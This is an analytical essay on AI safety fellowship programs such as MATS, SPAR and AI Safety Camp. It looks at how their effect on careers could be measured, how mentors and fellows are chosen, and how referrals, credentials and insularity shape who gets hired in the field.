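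The approach relies on selection being imprecise near the cutoff for acceptance, and there is good evidence that it is. In three recent rounds, MATS found that application data explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. That comparison excluded the weakest applicants, so scores may still be useful across the whole pool. SPAR, another mentored research program, tells applicants that the difference between those it accepts and rejects "can be small".

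Small samples are a bigger problem. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Suppose an evaluator compares the 60 fellows closest to the admission cutoff with 60 applicants who narrowly missed it, and finds that 75 percent of the fellows and 60 percent of the near-misses work in the field. The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 17 points, so the program might have had no effect. Combining four rounds of that size would cut the margin to about 8 points. Smaller programs would have to pool their data.

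Some near-miss applicants will also have joined a different fellowship. Christopher Clay compiled profiles of more than 600 alumni for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that over 10 percent had gone on to another fellowship. If rejected applicants do the same, the comparison shows what MATS adds over the next-best program, and funders can't use it to estimate the value of fellowships compared with having none.

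A commenter who has worked with the bootcamp organiser ML4Good objected that a program may exist mainly for its three best participants, and that its effect on them can't be judged from near-misses. When another commenter raised a similar concern about exceptional applicants, Thomas-Walters answered that such applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without the program. This answer is good if the outcome is getting a job, but weaker if the outcome is founding an organisation, as Hobbhahn did. Organisers may also be worse at spotting their best people than they think. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

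Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that the program aims mainly to speed people up, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The near-miss design can account for this if the evaluator records when each person started their first job in the field. Kidd also opposed choosing fellows by lottery, since mentors volunteer their time and want to pick whom they work with, but a study of past applicants would not need a lottery. Even a clear result would not show whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job.

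No program seems to have done such a study yet. In 2023 ERA said it was evaluating its impact and might publish the results, but Thomas-Walters found no comparison group there either. After reading the audit, ML4Good published its impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

Any study comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants should measure motivation directly, for example by asking both groups how many hours they spent on AI safety in the past month and whether they had applied for anything else. Rejection can itself discourage people, especially those who were unsure they belonged in the field, so if fellows are working harder a year later, part of the gap may come from the effect of rejection on the other group.

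## When connections decide who gets in

A fellowship can change careers and still favour people who already know the right researchers. Critics say that contacts help people get into fellowships, that employers treat a program's name as proof of ability, that referrals shut out equally good outsiders, and that a small circle ends up thinking alike. The best evidence is about referrals, but it comes from only about 30 interviews. MATS has published enough detail about its admissions to show where contacts could help an applicant, but not how often they do.

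### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS chose its mentors before its scholars. Researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, and the executive team considered, among other things, what "trusted experts" thought of each person and their research. Seven of the 23 mentors had mentored for MATS before. The mentors picked their own scholars, since MATS considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. They accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants, though individual mentors' rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent.

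A mentor's friend may have had an advantage, but many mentors also set applicants demanding tasks. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open research problem. He took 30 of them into a month-long online course and kept ten, based mainly on their work in a final research sprint. For projects that needed programmers, MATS paid the company CodeSignal to test applicants' coding. Forty percent of the accepted scholars had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants.

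MATS could afford to test only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors read the applications and chose who would take a test. A good programmer with an unusual CV might never have been tested.

One mentor told MATS that they knew an applicant personally. MATS asked the mentor to score applicants on a spreadsheet, and the mentor later complained that this took a lot of time "without offering huge benefits". The safeguard depended on the mentor disclosing the conflict, and a mentor who finds the process a nuisance has less reason to disclose another conflict.

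Admission to the extension depended more on insiders' opinions. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the marks that MATS alumni gave the scholar's research plan, and whether the scholar had won outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS valued these grants as an external check on the research, but acknowledged that mentors might give grantmakers their opinion of a scholar, so the same opinion could count twice. It added that scholars sometimes hid problems from mentors for this reason. Still, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants.

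MATS has since made both stages more formal. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors for the winter of 2024–25. Twelve advisers rated them from 1 to 10 and declared any conflicts of interest. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and took some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It also accepted one late applicant who was "very prominent in the field".

MATS calls the arrangement a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick scholars. One commenter objected that outsiders could not judge the chain without knowing who the advisers were. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, but later named ten of the 12. With those names public, outsiders can at least see that Nanda and Lee Sharkey had been MATS mentors the winter before and that Marius Hobbhahn was a former scholar.

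How MATS selects fellows has changed more. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, a language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest against set criteria before mentors ranked anyone. For autumn 2026, applicants to the empirical track also took one or two standardised tests before mentors saw their applications. MATS still asks for two references but contacts them only later. In 2025, it sent referees its own questions instead of asking for letters.

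A scoring formula can favour insiders even when contacts don't count towards the score. In MATS's summer 2026 empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's overall score. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their preferred projects, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose a physicist and a former fellow each score 80 out of 100 for research. If MATS classes the physicist's experience as distant and the fellow's as directly relevant, the fellow keeps the 80, while the physicist's score falls to 48 and she loses 16 points overall. Preferring relevant experience is reasonable, but an earlier fellowship is one of the easiest ways to get it.

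Contacts can also help applicants prepare. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer, including 13 hours on questions for particular mentors. An applicant with a friend in an earlier round could ask that friend what those mentors look for, even if no mentor recognised the applicant's name.

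### Skill and credential

MATS alumni credited their success with employers to both skills and credentials. In the 2024 survey, 54 percent of the 72 respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job. When MATS asked how the program had helped, 49 percent said it had improved their research or technical skills. Thirty-eight percent said it had given them "legible" career capital, the kind an employer can easily recognise, and 8 percent said it had not contributed. If only the 39 people who had got past a first round answered, about 19 cited skills and 15 cited career capital.

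Some alumni, such as Nina Panickssery, gained both skills and a credential. One alum attributed their alignment job to the skills and workshop paper they gained at MATS. A large employer could separate the effects of skill and credential by hiding fellowship names from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the shortlists. If alumni did much worse with the names hidden, the credential would account for much of their success in getting shortlisted.

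Even so, an employer can learn something from an applicant's admission to such a selective program, and much less from a rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an analysis of rejection letters from 2026, points out that programs turn away some good applicants only because they don't have enough places. An employer who interviews only MATS alumni will miss these people.

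That analysis proposes that programs refer applicants they narrowly rejected to each other, and mentions that someone is already building a shared database of applicants. That could help people who were unlucky once. But if every program can see who the others turned down, one poor judgement could also count against an applicant at all of them.

Another worry is that each fellowship helps people get into the next, so a newcomer loses a place when someone else takes a third. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* distinguishes part-time, unpaid programs from more selective fellowships. It puts the chance of getting into SPAR at about 20 percent in autumn 2025, and into MATS at about 5 percent in summer 2026. Of the 24 people on the ERA Fellowship's list for summer 2026, at least six mention an earlier fellowship or similar program in AI safety or governance.

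Still, most of the ERA biographies mention no earlier fellowship, so people can evidently get in without one. Some people may take a second fellowship because they can't find a job. AI Safety Camp argues that the field now lacks money for salaries and people to manage organisations more than it lacks training. If so, adding fellowships would mostly increase the number of people competing for jobs.

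Prestige may also attract the wrong applicants. TilmanR argues in *TilmanR's Shortform* that established programs draw people who care about reputation, while new ones draw people who trust the community and like taking risks. TilmanR took part in ARENA's first round and helped organise the first Pivotal fellowship. TilmanR suspects that joining a new program might be loosely correlated with later success. This is only an impression, but it gives funders a reason not to rank programs by fame.

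People who know AI Safety Camp have debated how much of its value comes from signalling to employers and how much from testing one's fit for research. An independent researcher who interviewed participants had expected signalling to matter most, but ended up attributing 35 percent of the value to testing fit and 30 percent to signalling. A camp organiser broadly agreed. The two aims can conflict. A participant who is testing her fit should feel free to find out that she hates research and stop, but if employers look for the camp on CVs, stopping hurts her chances with them.

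One MATS alum described the experience as slightly negative, "making me feel like I didn't have my place" in the AI safety community, and became less involved. The alum wondered whether this was a realisation "for the better", and did not put all the blame on MATS. It can be hard to tell whether someone in this position has learned that the work doesn't suit them, or is a capable person whom other scholars made to feel like an outsider.

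### When jobs go by referral

Employers like referrals because a stranger's application takes time to check, and language models have made polished applications easy to produce. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".

*AI safety is maturing* draws on eight interviews with people at AI safety organisations about hiring for operations, management and similar roles. Four said that personal connections were their most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. Referrals may matter less for most fellows because they are seeking research jobs, where employers can also judge candidates by their papers and coding tests.

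For *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the same interviewers spoke to 25 more people, including 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Five people involved in hiring described screening candidates' values with questions that favoured those who had attended the right events, done the right programs or learned the field's vocabulary. One outsider complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Seven of the professionals had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable. Most of them had come forward after the first article, which probably attracted people with a grievance, but the employers' own descriptions of their screening are harder to dismiss.

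Employers have some reason to want people who know the field. A commenter on the first article, who had run a small AI safety group, argued that a manager who can't follow the field's disagreements about strategy will be hard to promote. That justifies testing whether candidates understand those disagreements, but not asking which conferences they have attended.

A pseudonymous product designer makes a more personal complaint in *Is EA's AI safety work leaving impact on the table*. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and funds much of AI safety. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months while showing the designer's work in its fundraising materials. The designer saw the same people appear "first as fellows, then facilitators, then founders". The designer doesn't name the organisation, so nobody can check its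 side.

The designer also argues that referrals keep the movement about 70 percent male, because three in four people refer someone of their own gender. But if men and women make referrals equally often, only 60 percent of the people referred would be men (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), so referrals would shrink the male majority. Referrals could still do harm if open applications would have produced a more balanced group.

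Referrals also mean that counting the careers a fellowship has changed can overstate what the field gained. Suppose AI safety organisations fill ten jobs with fellowship alumni, all hired by referral. Without the referrals, equally good outsiders would have filled eight of the jobs. The field has then gained at most two hires, and less if somebody almost as good would have taken the other two jobs. A funder who credits the fellowship with ten new researchers overstates its effect at least fivefold.

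Nobody knows whether eight is the right number. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role, and a hiring manager elsewhere routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, which suggests that outsiders could fill most jobs. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, and employers sometimes leave jobs empty for months.

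Referrals can also improve the match between a person and a job. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for 12 weeks knows whether she admits mistakes and what she does when an experiment fails. If she follows the mentor's advice and joins a team where she does much better work, the field gains even though someone else would otherwise have taken the job. But mentors can only compare people they know, so their advice is more useful for choosing between two fellows than between a fellow and a stranger.

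Contacts can also create jobs. AI Safety Camp's alumni include two founders and four employees of Apollo Research. People who start an organisation together don't take anyone's existing job, although their funding might have paid for something else. In the hypothetical case, if two alumni met at the fellowship and founded a team that hired five outsiders, the field could gain more than one would expect from the original ten jobs.

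There is good evidence outside AI safety that contacts affect who gets jobs. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users. LinkedIn had randomly varied which new contacts it recommended, so the researchers could separate the effect of the contacts from the fact that ambitious people make more of them. Moderately weak ties, meaning acquaintances with some mutual contacts, led to more job moves than close ties did.

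This makes it more plausible that fellowships help participants get jobs by introducing them to people. It also suggests that an outside researcher met at a talk may be more useful for finding work than a close friend from the same round. But AI safety is so small that two near-strangers may have dozens of acquaintances in common, so the LinkedIn categories may not fit. The experiments measured who moved to which job, so they don't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. They therefore support the claim about the alumni's ten jobs much better than the claim about the field's two hires.

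### Thinking alike

Recruiting through friends may also lead people in a field to make the same mistakes. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* argues that if newcomers must accept the same basic texts before anyone takes them seriously, everyone is more likely to be wrong about the same things. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts what mistakes the movement had made, "being too insular" and "not enough independent thought" were among the most common themes, though opinions differed widely.

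A similar criticism appears in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds MATS. Transformer warns that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake groupthink for truth. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this research "misguided" and attributed the surge to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Someone who runs an AI safety program agreed, in a comment on Transformer, that the field puts too much emphasis on fast progress.

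MATS has had the same worry about itself. In 2024 it had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and it feared that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field. Mechanistic interpretability had featured in 37 percent of that winter's scholar talks, which MATS decided was too much. A year later, interpretability researchers made up 28 percent of mentor applicants but only 18 percent of those accepted. MATS can therefore counter a research fashion as well as spread one, but this also means a few people's judgement about what is fashionable affects what a large share of newcomers work on.

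AI Safety Camp presents itself as an alternative that aims to serve people outside the Bay Area and London. Its tenth round included legal regulation and campaigns to slow AI down alongside technical research. The camp argues that funders who are unsure which approach will work should support this variety. One commenter reported hearing criticism that the camp's scope was far too broad. The organisers have strong opinions, including that jobs at OpenAI do more harm than good, so the camp may widen the range of views in the field without being neutral.

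AI Safety Camp's online format helps people who can't relocate, such as a parent in Nairobi with a full-time job. But remote fellows in the 2022 programs made fewer contacts than those who met in person, so she may still struggle to find people who could refer her for a job. The camp could help by introducing each participant to two or three researchers outside their team, starting with participants who know nobody in the field.
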